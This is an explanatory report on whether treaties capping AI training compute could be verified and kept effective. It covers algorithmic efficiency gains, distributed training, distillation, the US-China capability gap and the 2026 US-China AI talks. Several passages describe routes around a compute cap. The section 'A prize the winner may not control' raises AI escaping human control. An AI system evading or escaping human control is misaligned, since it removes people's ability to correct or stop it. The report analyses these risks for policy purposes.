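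Inspectors could also respond to an alarm in stages. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear accounting, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. The operator might first have to explain the alarm and submit that hour's work to be re-run. Inspectors would visit only if the results didn't match. This would be quicker than sending people each time and would expose less of the site.

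Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the triggers should be. States would probably argue about this, because making triggers more sensitive would reduce missed violations but bring in more foreign inspectors. They would also have to revisit the question regularly. The chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change enough every 6 to 24 months that inspection procedures would need continuous revision.

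## Measurements: how well a compute limit restrains AI capability

Even a perfect inspector could confirm only how much computation a developer had used, and the same amount produces a more capable model each year. A fixed compute cap would therefore allow increasingly capable models. By recent estimates, a treaty meant to hold AI capability steady would have to halve its cap every three to nine months. Nuclear inspectors can use the same threshold for decades because a kilogram of plutonium does not become more potent.

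### How fast training becomes more efficient

Better designs, training methods and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the much older GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, calculates that this comparison implies a two- to fivefold gain in training efficiency each year.

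For some time the usual figure was threefold a year, which came from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The study's data end in 2023 and exclude post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

Most estimates of how fast compute requirements fall for a given capability use one of two methods. The first is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. This often relies on a handful of models, and for one level it gave a 30,000-fold fall per year. The second is to assume an equation that links compute, capability and time, and fit it to the data. The results depend on the assumptions, such as whether all developers are equally efficient at any one time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale, and its methods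 give central estimates of 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold per year. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is 10-fold per year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wrote the strictest draft treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied the first method to models from 2023 to 2025 and found a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how it averaged the results. Its overall guess for the following year was 20. In the discussion of the paper, a critic objected that a few wastefully trained models, such as Grok 3, drove the result. Removing two of them lowered the higher figure to 44 and left the lower one at 16. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but forecast that the compute needed to match one leading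 Chinese model would fall almost thirteenfold in a year.

Experiments give lower figures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested older and newer designs on small training runs, extrapolated the results to large ones, and found a gain of a little over twofold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* used records from a public contest in which entrants train a small language model as fast as possible. It found a gain of 1.6 times a year with the data held fixed, and about 2.2 times with better data. Neither study covers post-training, which may explain much of the gap.

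The newest estimate, from October 2026, is about 2.5 times a year, with a range equivalent to 1.5 to 7.5 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four sources to produce it. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the falling cost of running a model, in order to estimate how much work AI researchers could do on a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI's older figure is more directly relevant to a cap on training, but much less certain.

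### What happens to a cap of 10^26 FLOP

If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, a run at the cap after t years is worth:

cap × r^t

If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP would after three years match what once took 2.7 × 10^27. It would match 1.6 × 10^27 at Tadepalli's rate of 2.5 times a year, and 10^29 at Epoch AI's rate of ten times a year. To hold capability steady, the treaty would have to divide its cap by about 27, 16 or 1,000, respectively. The table also shows how many H100 chips, running at half their top speed, could reach the lowered cap in 100 days. Reaching the original cap in that time would take about 11,700 chips.

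| Yearly gain | Cap needed after three years | H100s to reach it in 100 days | Cap must halve every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Tadepalli) | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 750 | 9 months |
| 3× (the 2024 figure) | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 430 | 8 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 10^23 FLOP | 12 | 4 months |
| 20× (MIRI) | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 | 3 months |

After three years at the newest rate, inspectors would be looking for clusters that draw about a megawatt, which are hard but not impossible to find. At tenfold a year, they would be looking for a dozen chips, fewer than the 16 that the strictest draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Ordinary treaty reviews would be far too slow at either rate. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention hold a review conference about every five years, and in that time the cap would loosen by a factor of about 100 at the newest rate and 100,000 at tenfold a year.

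These rates may overstate the drift under a treaty that everyone followed. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how fast developers reproduce a capability that a larger model already has. Those developers can learn from the larger model. Under a universal cap, nobody would train larger models, so new capabilities should arrive more slowly than copies of old ones.

Algorithmic progress may also loosen a compute limit in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain to two changes, the adoption of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both help large runs more than small ones. The transformer's advantage over an older design was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, a low cap would loosen more slowly than a high one, but a single discovery could still loosen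 it faster than a schedule based on average progress allows for. The pattern comes from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP, so it is uncertain at the sizes a treaty would cover.

### Inference, distributed training and distillation

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question. "Reasoning" models do this by working through many intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, which were leading commercial systems, gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares the improvement on some tests to that from the transformer architecture. Daley points out that a model can gain abilities this way without a new training run, so a cap on training does not prevent it.

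Long inference still uses chips, so a treaty that limited their number would restrain it too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites reports that a single evaluation at the highest level of performance can cost thousands of dollars. But this limit would also loosen over time, as each chip did more work. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

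Distributed training splits one training run across distant sites. Chips normally exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to several hundred steps before sharing its results. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used a version of this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Models trained this way scored 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

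According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), companies have already trained several leading models by combining several of their own data centres. These sites are large enough to show up in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that developers will build data centres of several gigawatts before they spread training over long distances.

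Training over the open internet is harder to see and much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over ordinary connections. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, puts the number of participants at about 20, each with eight chips, and compares the result to a good model of 2023 or 2024. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text, and the model learned from 1.1 trillion pieces:

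6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The largest AI training runs over the internet have used about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4, which is below the lowest cap in any of the detailed treaty proposals. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that such runs have grown about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, but are unlikely to catch up this decade. Splitting a run also wastes compute. Eight groups of chips achieve about as much as two-thirds of the compute would in one place, and by extrapolation 10,000 groups would need six times the compute to match a single site. Even so, a network as powerful as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, could complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Internet training is therefore a serious problem for a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP and, for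 now, a minor one for a cap of 10^27.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The clearest measurement is an old one from DistilBERT, a compressed version of a 2018 language model, which kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the training compute. The evidence for frontier models is indirect. Epoch AI thinks distillation may help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Chinese developers' reported worries about losing access to the outputs of American models also suggest that the gain from distillation is substantial.

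Distillation spreads existing capabilities but does little to create new ones, because someone first has to train the larger model that the smaller one learns from. Developers usually report only the compute used for the smaller model, so a treaty that counted compute the same way would miss the larger amount used to train the original. If the larger model was trained before the treaty, inspectors cannot undo the advantage it provides.

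### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems can do the research that makes training more efficient, each improvement helps produce the next one without new chips. Tadepalli models when this loop would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or those tasks become the bottleneck. New ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of research effort has to at least double the work that AI researchers can do on the same chips. The central estimate is that each doubling multiplies this work by 2.1, just above the required factor of 2.

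Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which reflects the spread of the evidence and is not a forecast. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and large training runs. A treaty that restricted those chips would make the loop harder to sustain than it is in the model. Epoch AI's February analysis likewise argues that a shortage of training compute would slow AI researchers, but it still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year after AI takes over the research. To offset that gain, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^21 that year, which one H100 could reach in 12 days.

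The evidence by late 2026 shows that AI is doing more of the research, but it is less clear whether this is making capabilities improve faster. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic's models now beat people at speeding up model training when both have the same limited time. It also notes that Anthropic's tests place its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. Those tests predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models released in the autumn.

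An experiment by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, is evidence against a large speed-up. METR had AI agents try to improve the same kind of small training run that Gundlach studied. It spent more than $10,000 on them, but estimated that the spending had stopped being worthwhile somewhere between $0 and $3,000. People have been refining that code since 2024, so the easy gains may already have been made. That could explain why Anthropic's models did better on a similar task. Epoch AI also argues that even millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide up their work and combine the results.

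### What it would take to keep the cap effective

Defenders of compute limits reply that the most capable models still need the most compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Companies would be unlikely to pay for that growth if better methods could fully replace compute. A cap would therefore slow progress even if it could not stop it.

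A compute limit would slow progress less if it capped only the size of each training run. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that site could complete a permitted run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days and then start another. Developers would therefore have ample computing power for the experiments that make the cap obsolete.

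Treaties can also change their limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for this and restricts research as well as chips. Finke envisages raising a cap in steps as the risks fall, but negotiators would have to agree on regular cuts to the cap just to keep AI capability from rising.

Every remedy requires inspectors to see more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets out many of the options in the table.

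| Cause of drift | Possible remedy | Added intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training | Lower the cap | Inspection of ever smaller clusters |
| Longer inference | Monitor what finished models do | Exposure of customers' and governments' uses of AI |
| Distributed training | Limit the memory of unmonitored clusters; watch for suspicious data traffic | Checks on small owners and internet providers |
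| Distillation | Count the larger model's compute; control access to its answers | Checks on where training data came from |
| New methods | Restrict research | Interviews with scientists and access to their projects |

Lowering the cap is easiest at first, because inspectors would be checking the same sites with the same instruments. Each further cut is harder because, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, reassuring other states requires more access, while the amount of access a state can safely allow stays the same.

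Monitoring inference is more intrusive from the start than monitoring training. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few chips, so inspectors would have to find small clusters and learn what they were being used for. If dangerous results required a lot of inference, inspectors could check only large sites.

Restricting research would slow several kinds of drift at once, but it would require inspecting people as well as machines. Barnett thinks still so few researchers can advance the frontier that others would notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. But states might refuse inspectors access to classified programmes, and interviewing researchers would achieve little once AI systems did the research. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

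That may be too pessimistic for a treaty that starts with a cap of 10^26. If the cap were lowered at the newest rate, inspectors would have to cover clusters of 750 H100s after three years, or after 14 months at tenfold a year. A treaty could probably postpone restrictions on research for about that long, unless a new discovery or automated research shortened the delay.

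## Estimates of the advantage from leading in AI

On most public tests in 2026, the best Chinese AI models were about three to eight months behind the best American ones. The value of that lead is much harder to estimate. Customers already spend billions of dollars on AI, and the newest models find software flaws fast enough to worry intelligence agencies. But the claim that a leader could gain lasting power over its rivals is still a forecast, though some politicians treat it as fact. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*).

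### What a limit would cost in money

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annualised revenue of more than $65 billion by August 2026. That is about $178 million a day, more than the IAEA spends on verification in a year, so inspection would cost little compared with the revenue of the businesses it affected.

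The sum is still small for a country, at about 0.2% of US output of roughly $30 trillion, and some of the customers are abroad. Sales also don't measure how much more those customers produce. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Epoch AI concluded that the models could not yet automate that work. An AI research group should benefit from AI sooner than most employers, so gains elsewhere are probably smaller.

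Investors are paying for gains they expect later. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese developer Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but a price of about 600 times annual revenue makes sense only if growth continues for many years.

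A cap on training runs would let companies keep selling their existing models, but they would lose the growth that better models might bring. Estimates of that loss depend almost entirely on how much growth AI is forecast to add. If unrestricted AI would add one percentage point to annual US growth, and a treaty prevented all of it for five years, the country would forgo about $4.5 trillion. At a tenth of a point, the loss would be about $450 billion. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit would expect AI to raise growth substantially for years, which would put the loss they perceive near or above $4.5 trillion.

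Leading developers would lose more from a treaty than their customers would. Cloutier and colleagues think that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If a treaty stopped the best models from improving, cheaper models would probably match them within months and force the leading developers to cut their prices. Customers would still have AI and would pay less for it. The companies with the most to lose would also be the best able to lobby against the treaty.

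### Hacking, code-breaking and drones

The clearest evidence of a security advantage comes from hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to a model called Mythos Preview. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). An attacker who had the model first could have used it to look for the same bugs. In June the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

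Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled. A full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. No one was defending the network, so the results may overstate what a model could do against a well-protected target.

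AI hacking skills spread quickly. In an Epoch AI experiment, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw because the fix shows where to look. A state's lead in hacking therefore also gives defenders time to repair their systems before everyone has the same tools.

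Code-breaking could give a state an advantage that no public test reveals. During the Second World War, Britain read messages enciphered on Germany's Enigma machines, and Germany kept using the machines because it didn't know they had been broken. An AI system that found a weakness in a widely used cipher would be similarly valuable to its owner until others discovered it or replaced the cipher.

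There is little public evidence about military use of AI. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and predicts that a government could deploy a new capability of this kind within weeks. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, argued that China's leading developers were civilian companies with little or no connection to the army. Both accounts could be true, since an army can download an open-weight model without the developer's help.

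Neither source measures how much the models improve the army's performance. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter restrictions on Chinese developers, so its account needs independent support. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, trained soldiers and supply lines. A country with the better model could still have the weaker drone force.

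### How long a lead lasts

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the first American model that performed as well as a new Chinese model and counting the time between the two. CAISI and AISI both do this with their own tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applies the method to hacking, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026) also tested an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the spring.

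| Source | Skill | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. The estimates in the table come from different tests, so together they don't establish a trend. On another index, which Willison cites, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

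Easy tests make the gap between Chinese and American models look smaller. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 42% and 80%. A model can also be far behind in score but only months behind in time. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a joint British and American test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Three months earlier, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen.

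Part of the hacking gap may be deliberate. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, reported that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The Chinese government could presumably ask for the original version.

Unreleased models add more uncertainty. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back more than Chinese companies do, the true American lead is longer than the table shows. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are also starting to keep their best models private, which would make the lead shorter.

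China is further behind in the number of AI copies it can run than in the quality of its models. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. An army or intelligence agency that needs millions of AI agents at once would notice this shortage more than a three-month gap in quality.

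### Why the same gap supports opposite views

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both countries improve at a steady rate. China will match today's American models in six months, and the lead is modest. But suppose that once AI reaches some level of ability, it takes over AI research and makes it ten times faster. By the time China reached that level, the United States would have made five years' worth of progress at the old rate. If AI made research only one and a half times faster, the United States would have made nine months' worth.

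All three cases start from the same six-month gap between released models, so measuring that gap cannot settle the argument. The speed-up from automated research is a forecast, and the evidence for it so far is mixed. The assumption that the follower couldn't close the gap by stealing the leader's models or training on their answers is also a forecast.

The lead that matters in practice also depends on how quickly each country puts its models to use:

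lead in use = lead in models + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Slow adoption doesn't eliminate a lead in AI unless the follower adopts faster than the leader. If both countries take two years to equip their armed forces with a new model, a country that develops the model six months earlier also deploys it six months earlier. If the leader takes 24 months and the follower takes 18, the advantage disappears.

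### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic described two possible outcomes of American competition with China in AI. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. Other countries build their economies on American AI, and the lead deters aggression. In the second, the United States does neither. Chinese models stay a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster than the United States does. It sells cheap AI systems around the world, and its hackers get into critical infrastructure.

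Anthropic's argument for a lasting lead rests on computing power. More chips allow more experiments, experiments produce better methods, and better models help to build their successors. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans predicting that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study projecting that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

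This claim is more cautious than Trump's. Anthropic describes a continuing contest, with no finish line after which one side has won for good. It also accepts that a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by adopting them faster. But it gives no probabilities for the scenarios, and the lead it hopes for is much longer than any in the table. The second scenario also weakens the case that a lead sustains itself, because China keeps up despite having far fewer chips of its own.

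In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with Google close behind. None of these American companies had turned an early advantage into a runaway lead. But all three have plenty of chips, so their example is weaker evidence about a rival that is short of chips.

A longer American lead could make a treaty easier or harder to reach. Anthropic believes that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when America is well ahead, because America then has more to offer or withhold. The history of the Baruch Plan suggests the opposite, since the Soviet Union would not accept a freeze while only the United States had the bomb. Anthropic's view is more plausible for an exchange of safety research than for a cap that would keep China a year or two behind.

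A large lead might also provoke the conflict it is supposed to deter. *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if China believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough, it might attack their data centres or move against Taiwan, where most of the chips are made. Bauschard similarly argues that China could see a growing American lead as a sign that it was running out of time to act. Neither offers evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, but a government could act because it feared a decisive advantage, even without proof of one.

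### If adoption sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They argue that the speed of this transformation will depend on people and organisations, which change slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to reform to shorten such delays, but they don't expect a more capable model to remove them by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which found that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

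Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to taking over AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This is evidence against a sudden acceleration, but it covers only the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the test with better ones.

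The slow-adoption argument is stronger for medicine and manufacturing than for hacking. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff to adopt AI, while a hacking unit needs only a model, chips and a target, and can act without its victims' consent. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available and want much more effort to go into making society resilient, so they would probably answer that defenders can adopt AI too.

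If a lead in AI brings only gradual benefits, a state gains little by cheating on a compute treaty, and a moderate chance of detection is enough to deter it. But governments that believe this also have less reason to want a treaty. Governments that expect a decisive advantage have the strongest reason both to want one and to fear that a rival will cheat.

### A prize the winner may not control

Bauschard finds a contradiction in a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet when he writes about China he assumes that whichever state builds the most powerful systems will control them. Bauschard asks why the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to matter more than factories, alliances and armies.

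Suppose a government thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. Compared with a world in which nobody builds the system, racing is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below one in eleven, or about 9%. But if a rival would build the system anyway, holding back doesn't remove the danger and lets the rival win. For this reason, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. On present measurements, the United States could slow down by three to eight months. A longer delay would need an agreement that also bound China.

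Nobody has measured the chance of losing control, and estimates vary widely. In this example, a government that puts the chance at 1% would keep racing, while one that puts it at 20% would want both sides to stop.

### Compared with biological and nuclear weapons

The United States could give up biological weapons, and both superpowers could cap their missiles, because more of these weapons would have added little military advantage. AI has no known point beyond which further improvement stops mattering. Scores on some tests do reach a ceiling, and GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both get about 99% on one set of high-school mathematics problems. But the better model still does much more on harder work, such as building software or breaking into it. If AI does bring a decisive advantage, gaining it would be more like building a country's first nuclear bomb than adding to an existing arsenal.

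Giving up weapons also saves a government the money it would spend maintaining them, whereas limiting AI reduces tax revenue and growth every year. Private companies and their customers bear much of that loss. Finke compares this with environmental treaties, which also ask countries to give up income in the short term to avoid a larger harm.

These commercial losses make a treaty harder to sign, but they add less to the temptation to break it in secret. To earn much from a forbidden model, a company would have to sell access to it, and customers and rivals would soon notice that it was too good to have been trained within the treaty's limits. A government could use the same model for espionage or weapons research without telling anyone. Negotiators estimating how much a state would gain by cheating should therefore give most weight to secret uses, for which there is the least public evidence.

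## The negotiating record on AI

No government has agreed to limit the computing power it uses for AI. The closest the United States and China have come is a plan, announced in September 2026, to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Two months later their presidents met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement covers chips or training runs.

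### Summits, a convention and the United Nations

The first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, ended with a declaration that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China and the United States signed it, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a limit that each company would set for itself. Later summits gave less attention to safety. China signed the closing statement in Paris in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI.

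The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence or limit compute, and China did not help draft it.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, so both could easily accept this commitment. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because neither would let the other examine the software in its nuclear command system.

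The UN General Assembly has passed several resolutions on AI since 2024, none of them binding. In August 2025 it set up a panel of 40 experts and a yearly conference of governments, but limited both to non-military uses of AI.

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Security Council for shared international rules. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Amodei wanted governments to start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

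Amodei's first step, a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, might not give governments much practice for the second, a compute treaty. The ban would be easy to sign because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids the weapons, but it would be at least as hard to verify as that convention. Jointly counting the chips in a few data centres would prepare governments better, though fewer of them would agree to it.

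### The US-China talks of 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May and told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he replied "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Before the trip, American officials had said they would explore a regular channel for talks on AI, in response to Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model could pose a global hacking risk.

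Reports of the result conflict. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the two countries had agreed on shared guardrails for the most powerful models, while the technology news site TNW noted that no signed text had appeared. Any agreement in May was probably only in principle, because four months later the two governments were still discussing whether to notify each other of accidents. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, a 2026 academic commentary from Fudan University in China, credits the visit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

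The talks became more specific in September. Shortly before Xi came to Washington, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI, although officials from both countries had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

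After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue's next exchange was due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain.

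Lonergan concludes that these steps are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary and aim to prevent accidents and misunderstandings between rivals. The table compares these steps with the compute treaties that researchers have drafted.

| | September 2026 agreement | Draft compute treaties |
|---|---|---|
| What each side gives up | Nothing | Training runs or chips above a limit |
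| What it discloses | Serious incidents, not yet defined | Chips, data centres and large training runs |
| How others check | No provision | Inspectors, instruments and national intelligence |
| What follows a violation | No provision | Varies, from sanctions to disrupting the project |

An emergency channel helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that reported an AI incident would also reveal a weakness in its own systems to its rival. Both governments will be tempted to wait until they know more, and in a fast-moving cyberattack the delay could make the warning useless.

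Trump showed little interest in going further. He told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). US prosecutors can punish a California company after something goes wrong, but they have no power over a Chinese state laboratory.

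Trump's main reason was to stay ahead of China, an aim he has often stressed, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Roytburg sees a gap between Trump's public statements and his officials' private diplomacy. The two are compatible, however, because a warning channel doesn't slow anyone's AI development. A limit on training would force the administration to choose between them.

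### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would help prepare for a treaty, because inspectors from both countries would eventually need to agree on how to interpret test results.

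Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Three days earlier, the United States had announced its new rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting with little progress on AI chips.

Bessent presented the military understanding as one of the trip's main achievements. He said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not start a major military operation by itself. He didn't mention any exchange of testing methods.

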